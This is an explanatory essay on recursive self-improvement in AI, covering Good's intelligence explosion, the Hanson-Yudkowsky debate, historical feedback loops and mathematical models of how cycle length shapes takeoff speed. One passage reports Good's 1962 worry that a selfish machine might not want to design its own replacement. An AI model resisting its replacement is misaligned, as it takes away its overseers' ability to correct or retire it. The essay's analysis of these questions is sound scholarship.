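# Recursive self-improvement and the speed at which an AI system's output becomes its input

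## What it means for an output to become an input

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then help produce the next. It is a kind of feedback loop, a process whose output becomes its own input. Such loops are common in technology (engineers design new computers on existing ones), and most do not lead to runaway growth. Whether a loop in AI development would do so depends on how much each improvement adds, how much of the work AI can do, what else the work needs, and how soon each improvement helps produce the next. The last factor has been called recursivity since 2008.

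The idea of the loop dates back at least to the British mathematician Good (1965), whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles those later machines would use.

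In his 1965 passage, Good puts the steps in order but doesn't say how long each one takes. If each machine needs a week to produce a better successor, ten generations take ten weeks. If each needs a decade, perhaps because the successor requires a new kind of factory, they take a century. The passage is consistent with both timelines, and with a series in which each machine improves on its designer by less than the last one did.

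Good had come closer to giving a rate three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined educating a machine, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine", after which medicine and information retrieval would make "giant strides every month". That phrase describes progress in the sciences the machines would work on, and the essay gives no figure for the time between one machine and its successor. The closest it comes is a remark that programmers of the day could modify a program "in minutes rather than weeks". Good therefore expected work on artificial intelligence to expand exponentially for about eight years. He was already inferring a rate of growth from the length of a cycle, though only in passing and about human programmers.

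### Yudkowsky's word and Hanson's reply

On 16 November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson published a blog post listing factors that let some competitors pull far ahead of others. In the comments, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed adding several more, including recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output "in some sense, becomes a resource input or a variant structure" (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Yudkowsky thought recursivity was one reason human brains took over the world while the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who built tools for improving tools, did not.

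Hanson worked many of the suggestions into his list. About this one he wrote, "Not sure I understand 'recursivity.'" He also did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage (earlier wins making later wins easier) than human teams with good tools.

Hanson's puzzlement is a little surprising, because he had described something similar four days earlier. In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second, and these relations can form a cycle. A set of tools may improve especially quickly when the "aiding cycles are short and the aiding relations are strong". By "short" he may have meant having few links more than taking little time, though the two often go together. His sentence also treats strength as a separate factor, which Yudkowsky's definition does not. The distinction matters because a result can go back into the process within an hour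 and still help very little.

A turn of the loop runs from one improvement, through its use in research, to the next improvement. The generation time is how long a turn takes, and the gain per turn is the factor by which capability or efficiency rises during it. A gain of 5% every week compounds to more than twelvefold in a year, so a fast loop with small gains can overtake one that yields a tenfold gain once a year.

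At a present-day AI company, one turn of the loop has many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the sequence: researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and put the winning ideas into a core training run. The turn is complete only when the resulting model has done research that contributed to a further improvement.

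Much of the recent economics research on recursive self-improvement concerns the strength of the feedback. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study how much each unit of capability in the present generation of models raises the capabilities of the next. Their basic equations include no delay between improving an algorithm and AI becoming more useful for research. This simplification is reasonable for finding the conditions under which progress accelerates, which is their purpose, but it assumes away the quantity Yudkowsky was trying to name.

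### Two ways back, and one way out

Yudkowsky's phrase "a resource input or a variant structure" joins two routes by which an output can return.

An output becomes a resource for further research when it adds to the supply of something research uses, such as labour, money or computing power. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are an example. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI had made those agents, so its earlier research was supplying labour for its current research. The ratio measures hours, not the value of the work, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such figures.

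The output can also return as a changed design, such as a better successor, training method or tool. Fortune (2026) described an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who set an AI agent to improve the code that trains a small language model. When Karpathy applied 20 of the agent's changes to a somewhat larger model, training went 11% faster. This gain came from changes to the code, not from more researchers or chips. The experiment did not complete the loop, though. Changes of this kind would still have to go into the model that runs the agent, and that model would have to find the next ones.

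Both routes, creating a new design and adding more of the same resource, appear in Good's 1962 essay. He worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger".

In practice the routes overlap. Anthropic measures its computing power as physical capacity times what it calls compute multipliers, which are discoveries that let a given amount of hardware do more. In the company's investor video of November 2026, which the software developer Willison (2026) transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown gave the example of a fourfold multiplier, which lets 25 units of computing power train a model that used to need 100. The discovery is a change of design, but it also adds to the company's resources by freeing 75 units for other work, including experiments. The distinction is still useful because a chip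 that is busy with one experiment is not available for another, whereas a better training method works in every run at the same time, and in a competitor's runs too if the competitor learns of it.

Some outputs do not become inputs. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in widely used software in the first weeks of an Anthropic programme called Project Glasswing. This may well be among the most valuable things the model has done, but fixing flaws in other people's software does not make the next Claude easier to build unless someone pays for the service and the money buys chips.

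That exception can be large. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms, and so feed directly back into research, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The broad ones feed back only through money. More capable AI raises revenue, which pays for computing power and data, and these produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this economic loop is already at work inside individual firms, and they expect it to be slower than the loop through algorithms. An AI system could therefore become far more useful to the world without its development speeding up much, or the reverse.

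### Takeoff, and three uses of one phrase

Takeoff is the passage from AI about as capable as people to AI far more capable. People disagree about how long it takes, and they measure the time differently. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists about a dozen definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses elapsed time: minutes to days is fast, months or years is moderate, and decades or centuries is slow. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The same takeoff could therefore be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. Hanson's position is also easy to misclassify, because he thought AI might make the economy double within months but rejected the idea that one project would leave all the others behind.

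The length of a takeoff is roughly the number of times the system's output must become its input, multiplied by how long each cycle takes. People who agree on the gain per cycle can still expect takeoffs of very different lengths if they disagree about how long a cycle takes.

The meaning of "intelligence explosion" has also drifted. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for capabilities that reach infinity at a finite date, which is a property of certain equations. A looser sense is more useful for describing the world, in which the term means an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less.

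The term "recursive self-improvement" causes the most confusion. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, found that people use it in three ways. In all three, what models can do feeds back into how models improve, but the uses differ in how much feedback they require.

In its widest use, "recursive self-improvement" covers any feedback from an AI system's output to its input. METR's researchers say Karpathy and Elon Musk use the term this way. A stricter use requires the feedback to be strong enough for growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, breaks this down into three conditions: the loop is closed, each model yields bigger improvements than the one before, and the process continues without losing efficiency to friction. A third use requires autonomy, as in Anthropic's definition of an AI system that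 can design and develop its own successor without people.

These camps are not settled. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the Anthropic piece, also described both versions in his newsletter in June 2026, calling the autonomous one "maximalist" and the one in which the productivity of AI companies compounds "more prosaic". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey that begins with Good, quotes both. People also disagree about the word "self". *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls it "easy" when AIs replace human AI researchers and develop other, better AIs. In the "hard" kind, an AI rebuilds itself in a more efficient form with its memories and goals intact.

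Whether recursive self-improvement is already happening depends on how the term is defined. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Under the broadest definition, using such code in AI development counts as recursive self-improvement, so it is already under way. Lambert agrees that models have become central to their own development but calls the process "lossy" because he expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. In the publication that reported the 80% figure, Anthropic said that "we are not there yet" by its own definition.

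Here "recursive self-improvement" means any feedback from AI capability to AI improvement, whether or not people take part and whether or not progress accelerates. A definition this broad conveys little. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it could fit almost any technology in human history, and they avoid the term in their technical work. But it leaves autonomy and acceleration as things to measure, whereas stricter definitions would make them part of the term's meaning.

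### What rapid compounding requires

Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from the claim that a machine "could design even better machines." The argument needs five premises to get from that claim to rapid compounding.

1. Outputs return. What AI systems produce has to go back into AI research, as a resource or as a changed design, in amounts that matter. Good's version secures this by definition, since a machine that surpasses people at everything surpasses them at designing machines.

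2. A turn is short, or AI can make it shorter. A training run, a round of experiments and the construction of a data centre all take time, and the argument needs them either to be quick already or to shrink as AI improves.

3. Each turn yields enough to outrun the rising difficulty of the next. The philosopher David Chalmers gave this premise a strong form in 2010, which Cunningham quotes as the "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. For progress to accelerate unaided, Cunningham and colleagues show, a 1% rise in the efficiency of AI algorithms has to raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, with the supply of researchers and chips held fixed. An associate editor of the volume that carried Good's 1962 essay saw the difficulty, and inserted a note that some scientific problems might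 hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

4. The loop covers enough of the work, and enough of what the work needs. If people must still choose the experiments or check the results, or if the experiments need computing power and data that better AI does not supply, then the parts outside the loop come to set the pace.

5. The ceiling is far off. Some components plainly have a near one: Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs at 50% efficiency and so can improve by no more than a factor of two. The argument needs the limit for AI as a whole to lie well above human ability. Good considered the possibility that machines would stall at uninspired work, useful for looking things up and for translation, and thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.

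## Engelbart, evolution and industry as test cases

In 2008 no AI system was doing much useful AI research, so anyone checking premises like Good's had to look at older feedback loops. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over several: a laboratory that built tools for its own use, natural selection, human culture, the chip industry and the world economy. These cases only partly support Yudkowsky's idea that recursivity helps explain why their outcomes differed. In some of them, the problem seems to have been that each cycle fed back too little improvement, regardless of its speed.

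### Engelbart's tools

Engelbart's 1962 paper *Augmenting Human Intellect* set out a programme to make people better at approaching, understanding and solving complex problems, whether a problem lasted "twenty minutes or twenty years" (quoted in Nielsen 2015). Designing better computer tools was one such problem, so his team could use the tools it built to build better ones. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

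Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which would use its tools to improve its tools and keep the results to itself until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. Engelbart's team was the closest real example he knew of, although Engelbart never suggested taking over the world. The team understood earlier than almost anyone what computer tools would look like, yet its tools did not seem to make it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson thought this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones accumulate across a big community of builders and users. He doubted that the team would have done much better even if it could have seen modern software. He asked why a small team of AIs was a reasonable worry if UberTool was not.

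Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools helped with only a small part of the work. Cutting and pasting makes it easier to type up an argument, but the hard part is thinking of one, which happens in the brain, where the software could not help. If Engelbart overestimated the share of writing effort spent dealing with the typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected improvement of 20% would be only 2%. The team also relied on progress made by everyone else. If a group creates 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%.

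Yudkowsky described this with a number, *k*, borrowed from nuclear physics. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. In his metaphor, it is the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. His example was an optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) applied to its own code. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster, and the extra speed lets it find proportionately more optimisations. Each round then adds a fifth of what the previous round added, so the total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. Faster rounds would make the compiler approach that limit sooner but would not raise the limit.

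By this account Engelbart's loop was weak, but not necessarily slow. Yudkowsky had defined recursivity as a speed, but nearly all of his argument in a post ten days later, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", was about how much the team gained from its own tools. Neither man estimated how long the team took to start using a new tool. It may not have been long, since the builders and the users were the same people.

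Macroresilience's *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* (2013) discusses a more commercial explanation. The computer scientist Alan Kay made the point by joking that Engelbart was trying to make a violin, and most people don't want to learn the violin. Engelbart dismissed ease of use, which mattered enormously in the mass market. This explains why his system failed to spread. It does less to explain why a team that had already learned the system did not pull ahead, although a larger market would have brought in money and perhaps the small insights that Hanson thought were missing.

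Hanson found the low estimates hard to believe. He questioned whether an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that most office work was irrelevant, because the improvements that mattered were those people could reinvest in still better tools. He doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse, though neither he nor Hanson had measurements.

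Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the 1980s, shows that a self-improvement loop can be short and direct without being strong enough to sustain itself. EURISKO worked by rules of thumb, some of which could rewrite other rules and even themselves, so its output changed its own design with no factory or market in between. It became champion at a war game called Traveller without ever having played a human before. Then it ran out of useful changes to make, even with Lenat stepping in to prune its rules. Yudkowsky considered it a more closed cycle than anything before it, and blamed its failure on a lack of insight, meaning abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Lenat had his own explanation, which Hanson found plausible and which led Lenat to a project called Cyc.

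### Natural selection, brains and culture

Natural selection produces organisms, and its output becomes input when later adaptations build on earlier ones. The process itself hardly changes. Organisms mutate, reproduce and survive or die in much the same way whether the result is a butterfly or a cat. Yudkowsky called the things being improved the object level and the process that improves them the meta level, and thought that only a handful of biological inventions had affected the meta level. His main example is sex, which recombines genes from different parents and probably speeds up later adaptation. Such inventions are rare partly because a trait has to help its carriers almost at once to spread, even if it would bring large benefits a thousand generations later.

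Evolution is a very slow loop. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that natural selection needs hundreds of generations to have any effect and millions of years to produce a complex new design.

Hanson tried to derive a prediction from the theory. If changes to the process matter most, the largest jumps in the record should coincide with them. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago, and judged that perhaps two of them changed the process. Yudkowsky objected that fossils and population counts measure the wrong thing. A new kind of wolf might use 10% more energy to hunt 20% better, replace the old kind, and leave fewer wolves in the forest. He would have preferred to measure how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. That would come closer to measuring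 speed, but it is hard to get from the fossil record, and Hanson had reason to ask what evidence did support the theory. They eventually agreed that the size of an innovation's effect depends on much more than whether it changes the process.

Yudkowsky had better evidence from hominid brains, which by his figures grew about fivefold in five million years under selection pressure that he took to be roughly constant. If better brains had become drastically harder to find, each step should have taken far longer than the last. But he pointed out that the passage from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Evolution works without understanding, yet it reached human intelligence without hitting an obvious limit. He saw no reason why an intelligent designer should hit one sooner.

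Yudkowsky gave a more careful interpretation in 2013, when he announced a longer report. The growth in brain size was evidence that additional brain tissue had become more advantageous, presumably because the wiring had improved. It did not directly show how much intelligence a larger brain adds, so fossil skulls do not provide a conversion rate from hardware to ability. Even this interpretation rests on one lineage, which people study because it succeeded, and reproductive fitness is a loose guide to skill at research. Determining whether improvements to AI become harder to find requires evidence from AI.

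Hominid evolution also provides little evidence about fast feedback. A cleverer hominid influenced its children's brains only through survival and mating, not by redesigning them, so each round of feedback took a human generation.

With culture, one person can pass an idea to another in a conversation, and the second person can improve it the same day. People use what they know to find more knowledge, and methods such as writing and science change how they search. Yudkowsky observed that a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. He described progress in brains under natural selection as linear or mildly accelerating, and progress in human technology as exponential or slightly faster while brains stayed about the same.

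Of these cases, this one best supports the idea that speed matters. But people also search differently from evolution. They can see why a design works and skip thousands of variants that selection would have had to test on living animals. Some of the time saved therefore came from shorter cycles and some from needing fewer of them, and we cannot tell from the record how much each contributed.

### Chip designers who use chips

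The chip industry looks much more like AI development. Engineers design processors on computers that contain earlier processors, so each new generation provides computing power for designing the next about as soon as it reaches their desks. For decades the result was Moore's Law, a steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which people in the debate often say took eighteen months. A commenter, Tim Tyler, argued that using chips to design chips was already a recursive process. If so, recursion is compatible with ordinary exponential growth.

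Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment about Intel's engineers in 2008. If they had to use computers from 1998, he guessed, the doubling time would rise from eighteen months to nineteen. If they instead received computers from 2018, sealed so that they got the speed but not the design secrets, he guessed it would fall to seventeen. The engineers used computers, but computing power was not what limited their progress.

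Yudkowsky contrasted this with an imaginary industry whose researchers run as software on the chips they design. With chips from six doublings ahead, those researchers would work 64 times as fast. If the research needed only thinking time, each doubling would take half as long as the one before. He used the example to show how differently two loops can behave when both fit the description "computers help to make better computers". He did not offer it as a realistic forecast.

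The same post illustrates this with bonds. If a man who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond paying $500 a year and spends the interest, his income rises only once. If he instead starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, his holding grows by 4% a year as long as he continues. Yudkowsky thought that the optimising compiler was like the single bond, and that Engelbart's work was like bonds whose interest was too low to buy many more.

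Yudkowsky said that his figures for Intel were guesses, and he invited anyone from the company to correct him. His guess about older computers is probably too small, because nobody could lay out a chip with two billion transistors without powerful machines. But a tool can be necessary without determining how fast the work goes, just as a laboratory needs electricity but would not double its discoveries if the supply doubled.

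Hanson was unhappy with the word "recursive" throughout this exchange. He asked whether it meant growth that accelerates or any circle of factors that help each other grow, since many such circles do not accelerate. He also asked how Engelbart could be "not recursive enough" if recursion was a particular change to an equation, which a system either had or lacked. Yudkowsky answered that the useful question was whether an outside intervention, such as adding computing power, would speed up progress tremendously or only a little. Hanson asked where the line between those two lay. Yudkowsky never drew one, though the test does not need a line if someone can measure the size of the response. But the test does not account for delay. An intervention might have a very large effect that takes ten years to arrive, in which case the loop would be strong but slow.

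### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson drew his main evidence from a longer record of history, which he saw as a series of growth modes. In each mode, population or output grew at a roughly steady percentage rate for a long period. Rare and fairly sudden jumps to a faster rate separated the modes. In an article from earlier in 2008, he put the doubling time at roughly 250,000 years for foragers, 900 years for farmers and 15 years for the industrial economy. In the passage Yudkowsky quoted in the debate, Hanson dated the transitions to about two million years ago for humans, 10,000 for farming and 200 for industry, with a possible earlier transition 600 million years ago for animal brains.

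If the pattern continued, the next mode would have a doubling time of "a week to a month", and the changeover would take a few years at most. Hanson thought the world was perhaps already due for it and would be substantially overdue in a century.

Hanson was also forecasting fast change, since an economy that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year. Yudkowsky expected an AI's sharp rise to take weeks or hours, so their timescales overlap. They disagreed more about whether one project could leave the others behind. Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

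The forecast extrapolates from only two earlier jumps in growth. Using the rounded doubling times above, growth sped up about 280-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Applying those factors to a doubling time of 15 years gives a new doubling time of roughly three weeks to three months, somewhat slower than the range Hanson gave. A third jump could also be larger or smaller than both earlier ones. Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

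He also offered only guesses about causes. He suggested that farming began once people had slowly accumulated enough knowledge of plants and animals to live in one place, and that industry grew out of networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough. If that is right, recursivity may partly explain his evidence, since a result reaches the next person who can use it sooner through a network of specialists than among scattered individuals. But farming also multiplied the number of people, and industry changed much more than communication.

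Hanson drew from this history his claim that AIs have no more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. People have repeatedly found ways to change things their ancestors had to accept, and each addition made it easier to improve everything else, but growth rates jumped only a few times. Hanson asked why the ability to change a mind's own design should be special. In a 2010 post he compared minds to cities, which work because thousands of details fit together, and which nobody understands well enough to redesign all at once. An AI that can edit every part of itself gains little from that ability unless it knows which edits would help.

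Yudkowsky thought that the design of the mind was special because it accounts for most of what minds accomplish and people had never been able to change it. Science and writing helped people use their brains better but did not change how the brain itself works. If each click of Engelbart's mouse had raised his IQ by a point, Yudkowsky wrote, "we would have had a situation on our hands". This is a good reason to expect a larger effect from an AI that can improve its own thinking. However, it does not answer Hanson's point about knowing which changes to make. EURISKO could rewrite its own rules but lacked that knowledge.

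### Extrapolating past a change of cause

The disagreement over these cases was partly about method. Yudkowsky thought that a trend is only as reliable as whatever produces it. Moore's Law came from human engineers thinking at human speed, so he argued that anyone who extends it to a time when much faster minds do the engineering is assuming that the engineers' speed made no difference. He would be "downright indignant" if progress slowed down after minds running a million times faster took over the research, but he would not say how much it would speed up.

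Yudkowsky tested Hanson's forecast of a one-month doubling time against two possibilities for the next big invention. If it were a series of drugs that each raised people's IQ by five points, he could believe that the economy would double every seven years or so, which would make one month too fast. If it were an AI able to redesign itself completely, he thought one month would be too slow. Hanson replied that he had never said all inventions would have the same effect. He meant his estimate to be unconditional, because it averaged over his uncertainty about what the next invention would be. That is a fair defence, but such an average is less useful to someone who already knows that the invention is AI.

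Hanson objected that everything is new in some respects, so a theorist can always find a reason why the past does not apply. He wanted to use ideas already tested on familiar subjects, as he thought the concepts of growth economics had been over decades, whereas Yudkowsky was relying on concepts he had worked out himself. Yudkowsky answered that the past often fits several accounts equally well. Moore's Law could depend on calendar time, on spending on factories and research that grew even faster than the chips improved, or on how much time researchers spent thinking. While people think at a constant speed, calendar time and thinking time predict the same curve. Once researchers think faster, the two accounts predict different curves, and the old data cannot show which is correct.

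Yudkowsky seems right about that, and it weakens any forecast that simply extends a past trend. But knowing that a cause has changed helps predict only the direction of the effect, and Hanson was asking for its size. Yudkowsky mostly accepted this and kept to qualitative predictions. More boldly, he argued that a process that begins to improve itself should either stall or explode, because a gradual takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a possibility he called a narrow "keyhole".

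He also said it would count against him to some degree if programmers pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability while the AI did little to improve itself. For most of the time since 2008, AI progress has looked much like that. Models now write much of the code at the companies that build them, so they contribute to AI development, but people still direct it. This feedback loop has neither stalled nor, so far, exploded. That doesn't refute the prediction, which was about an AI that can do the whole job, but it does make the middle ground between stalling and exploding look less narrow.

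### Separating speed from everything else

The older cases offer limited evidence about speed. EURISKO and the compiler show that feeding output back quickly does not produce lasting growth if each cycle yields too little. The chip industry shows that output can be fed back for decades without making growth accelerate. Culture suggests that shortening the cycle can matter a great deal, but language and abstract thought came with it, and later a much larger population, so the effect of speed is hard to isolate. Hanson's growth modes are even harder to interpret because a doubling time combines the length of a cycle with the gain from it. A fall from 900 years to 15 could come from shorter cycles or from larger gains per cycle.

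The one clean comparison in the debate comes from physics. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky noted that in a different arrangement, the output could double in a tenth of a second with the same *k*. Some neutrons leave a splitting atom immediately, while others appear only after its fragments have decayed. A reaction that needs the late neutrons to keep going grows more slowly. At that value of *k*, doubling takes about 1,155 generations in either arrangement. The average generation lasts about a tenth of a second in Fermi's reactor and less than a ten-thousandth of a second in the faster one, so the difference in delay alone makes growth 1,200 times as fast. A comparable test in AI research would keep the models, researchers and computing power the same and vary only how soon each improvement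 went into use.

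## How the length of a turn limits growth

The reactor arithmetic is one case of a general relation between gain and time. If each turn of the loop multiplies capability by a factor *G* and takes a time *T*, then

growth rate = ln *G* ÷ *T*

where ln is the natural logarithm. A company that improves its AI by 10% a month has a growth rate of ln 1.1 ÷ (1/12), or 1.14 per year. Twelve such turns multiply capability by 1.1¹² = 3.14, which is about 1.65 doublings. If each 10% took two months instead, the yearly factor would be only 1.77.

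Halving the length of a turn increases yearly growth more than doubling the percentage gain per turn, because gains compound. Starting from 10% a month, halving the turn produces two 10% gains each month, which compound to 21%, while doubling the gain produces 20%. Over a year, the growth factors are 9.8 and 8.9. But a shorter turn may also leave less time to find improvements. A six-month turn that yields 50% gives a factor of 2.25 a year. A three-month turn has to yield about 22.5% to match that, and at 20% growth is slower. A developer who cuts every training run short could therefore progress more slowly.

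Epidemiologists use the same relation for outbreaks. The number of people each patient infects corresponds to the gain, and the time from one infection to the next is the generation time. *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* notes that the number of people each patient infects, alone, gives no information about how fast a disease spreads. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* uses the formula above, assuming that every generation time equals the average.

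Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a doubling time alone doesn't show how long each turn of the loop takes or how much capability grows per turn, though it is easier to read off a graph. The doubling time is the generation time (the length of a turn) divided by the number of doublings per turn, so a loop that doubles capability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds.

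Suppose that a company's turn always takes six months but the gains grow, so that capability doubles in the first turn and rises 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold in the next three. The doubling time falls from six months to three months, then to about six weeks and three weeks, and keeps halving. Capability still remains finite at every date, although the doubling times alone might suggest that it would become infinite at a definite one. After ten turns, which take five years, it has risen by a factor with 308 digits.

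### When each doubling takes half as long

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) works out what would happen if computers did the research that makes computers cheaper. Solomonoff assumed that the human computer science community halves the cost of computing every four years, and that a community twice as large, counting machines as members, would halve it every two years. Money spent on machines enlarges the community, and a larger community lowers prices faster, so the same money then buys more machines.

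In his equations, the community reaches infinite size at a finite date for any positive level of spending. If the yearly budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at starting prices, this takes between four and five years. It takes about 11 years with a tenth of that budget and between 21 and 22 with a hundredth, so cutting spending a hundredfold delays it by only about 17 years.

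Solomonoff wrote that infinities like this one usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He thought the critical assumption was that costs would keep falling exponentially, which had so far required radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He still thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

Yudkowsky wrote down a simpler and better-known version of the argument in 1996, which the AI researcher Hutter (2012) quotes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* as a statement of "Solomonoff's law". As in Yudkowsky's imaginary chip industry of 2008, the researchers are programs running on the computers they improve, and computing speed doubles with every two years of their work. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely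 many doublings fit into four years. Hutter remarks that Moore's Law would then in a sense predict its own breakdown, through enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

In Solomonoff's own equations, a fall in the price of computing helps research immediately. In the simpler version, each doubling has to finish before the faster researchers can start on the next, so every doubling is a turn of the loop with a definite length.

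In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (1999) asked how much of the doubling the argument needs. He let computers produce knowledge at a rate that depended on their speed, and tried different assumptions about how speed rises with knowledge. If speed rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If speed rises with the square of knowledge, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec had expected knowledge to stay finite under assumptions between these two, and was surprised to find that under some of them it also reaches infinity at a finite date.

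Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, located much more closely the boundary between growth that stays finite and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. If a quantity grows at a rate equal to itself raised to some power, it reaches infinity for any power above 1, but takes longer as the power approaches 1. A power of 2 gives infinity at time 1, a power of 1.1 at time 10, and a power of 1.01 at time 100. If the rate is instead the quantity multiplied by one plus its own logarithm, which is only slightly faster than proportional, growth is doubly exponential (an exponential of an exponential) but never infinite. When Moravec squared the logarithmic factor, the quantity again reached infinity in a finite time.

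For example, suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to design the second. If the *n*th generation is *n* times as fast as the first, the turns take two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on, and their total grows without limit. The first hundred take about ten years and the first million about 29. If the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast, the whole infinite series takes 3.3 years, even though speed doesn't have to double every generation in this case either.

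All of these infinities disappear if a turn cannot get shorter than some minimum. If successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, ten doublings take just under four years. If no doubling can take less than six months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce a new chip, the same ten take seven years, with three years for the first two and four for the other eight. From the third doubling onwards, growth is an ordinary exponential, fourfold every year.

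The length of this minimum matters as much as whether there is one. With a minimum of one month, ten doublings take about four years and four months, not much longer than with no minimum. Growth then also settles into an ordinary exponential, but a very fast one, at a factor of 4,096 per year.

### Placing the turns in time

Most recent models of recursive self-improvement use differential equations that relate the speed of progress at each moment to capability at that moment. In a common form, the speed is proportional to capability raised to a power *p*, which reflects both the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of research. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential, and if *p* is larger, capability reaches infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians call such a date a singularity, and Ord calls growth that leads to one "singular".

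Such an equation leaves out the length of a turn. For example, let *p* be 2, measure time in years, and set both initial capability and the constant of proportionality to 1. Capability then doubles in the first six months and becomes infinite after exactly one year. Shortly before the end, it rises from 1,000 to 2,000 in a little over four hours. The equation allows this because each improvement speeds up research immediately, as if designing, training and deploying a new model took no time.

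Capability grows more slowly when feedback of the same strength works in steps instead of continuously. If a turn takes a year, capability is 2 after one year, when it would already be infinite in the continuous version, and about 3.3 million after five years. If a turn takes a month, capability is about 7 after one year and nearly 6 million after 18 months.

Ord compares the loop to a microphone near a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are so short that a continuous curve describes them well. In AI development, a step may last months or years, and the curve becomes misleading.

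He therefore builds a model from discrete turns and gives each one its own length. The *n*th turn takes a time *T*ₙ and adds some amount to capability. His main theorem is that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The lengths of all the turns add up to a finite time.
2. The amounts that all the turns add to capability have an infinite sum.

If the lengths of the turns have no finite sum, only finitely many turns can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so capability on that date is finite. If the amounts added have a finite sum, capability can never exceed the starting level plus that sum, however many turns take place. If the lengths have a finite sum but the amounts added do not, infinitely many turns finish before a certain date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

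Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner has to complete infinitely many stages to finish a race. A singularity requires both conditions to hold. If the lengths of successive turns shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, they fail the Zeno condition, and no gain per turn, however large, can produce a singularity. If they shrink as 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, even a constant gain per turn is enough.

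Two of Ord's examples show how much the length of a turn matters. In one, the *n*th turn takes 1/*n* times as long as the first, and each turn multiplies capability *A* by 2 to the power *A*, but there is no singularity. In the other, the *n*th turn is only slightly shorter, at 1/*n*^1.01 times the length of the first, and there is a singularity even though each turn adds just 1/*n* to capability.

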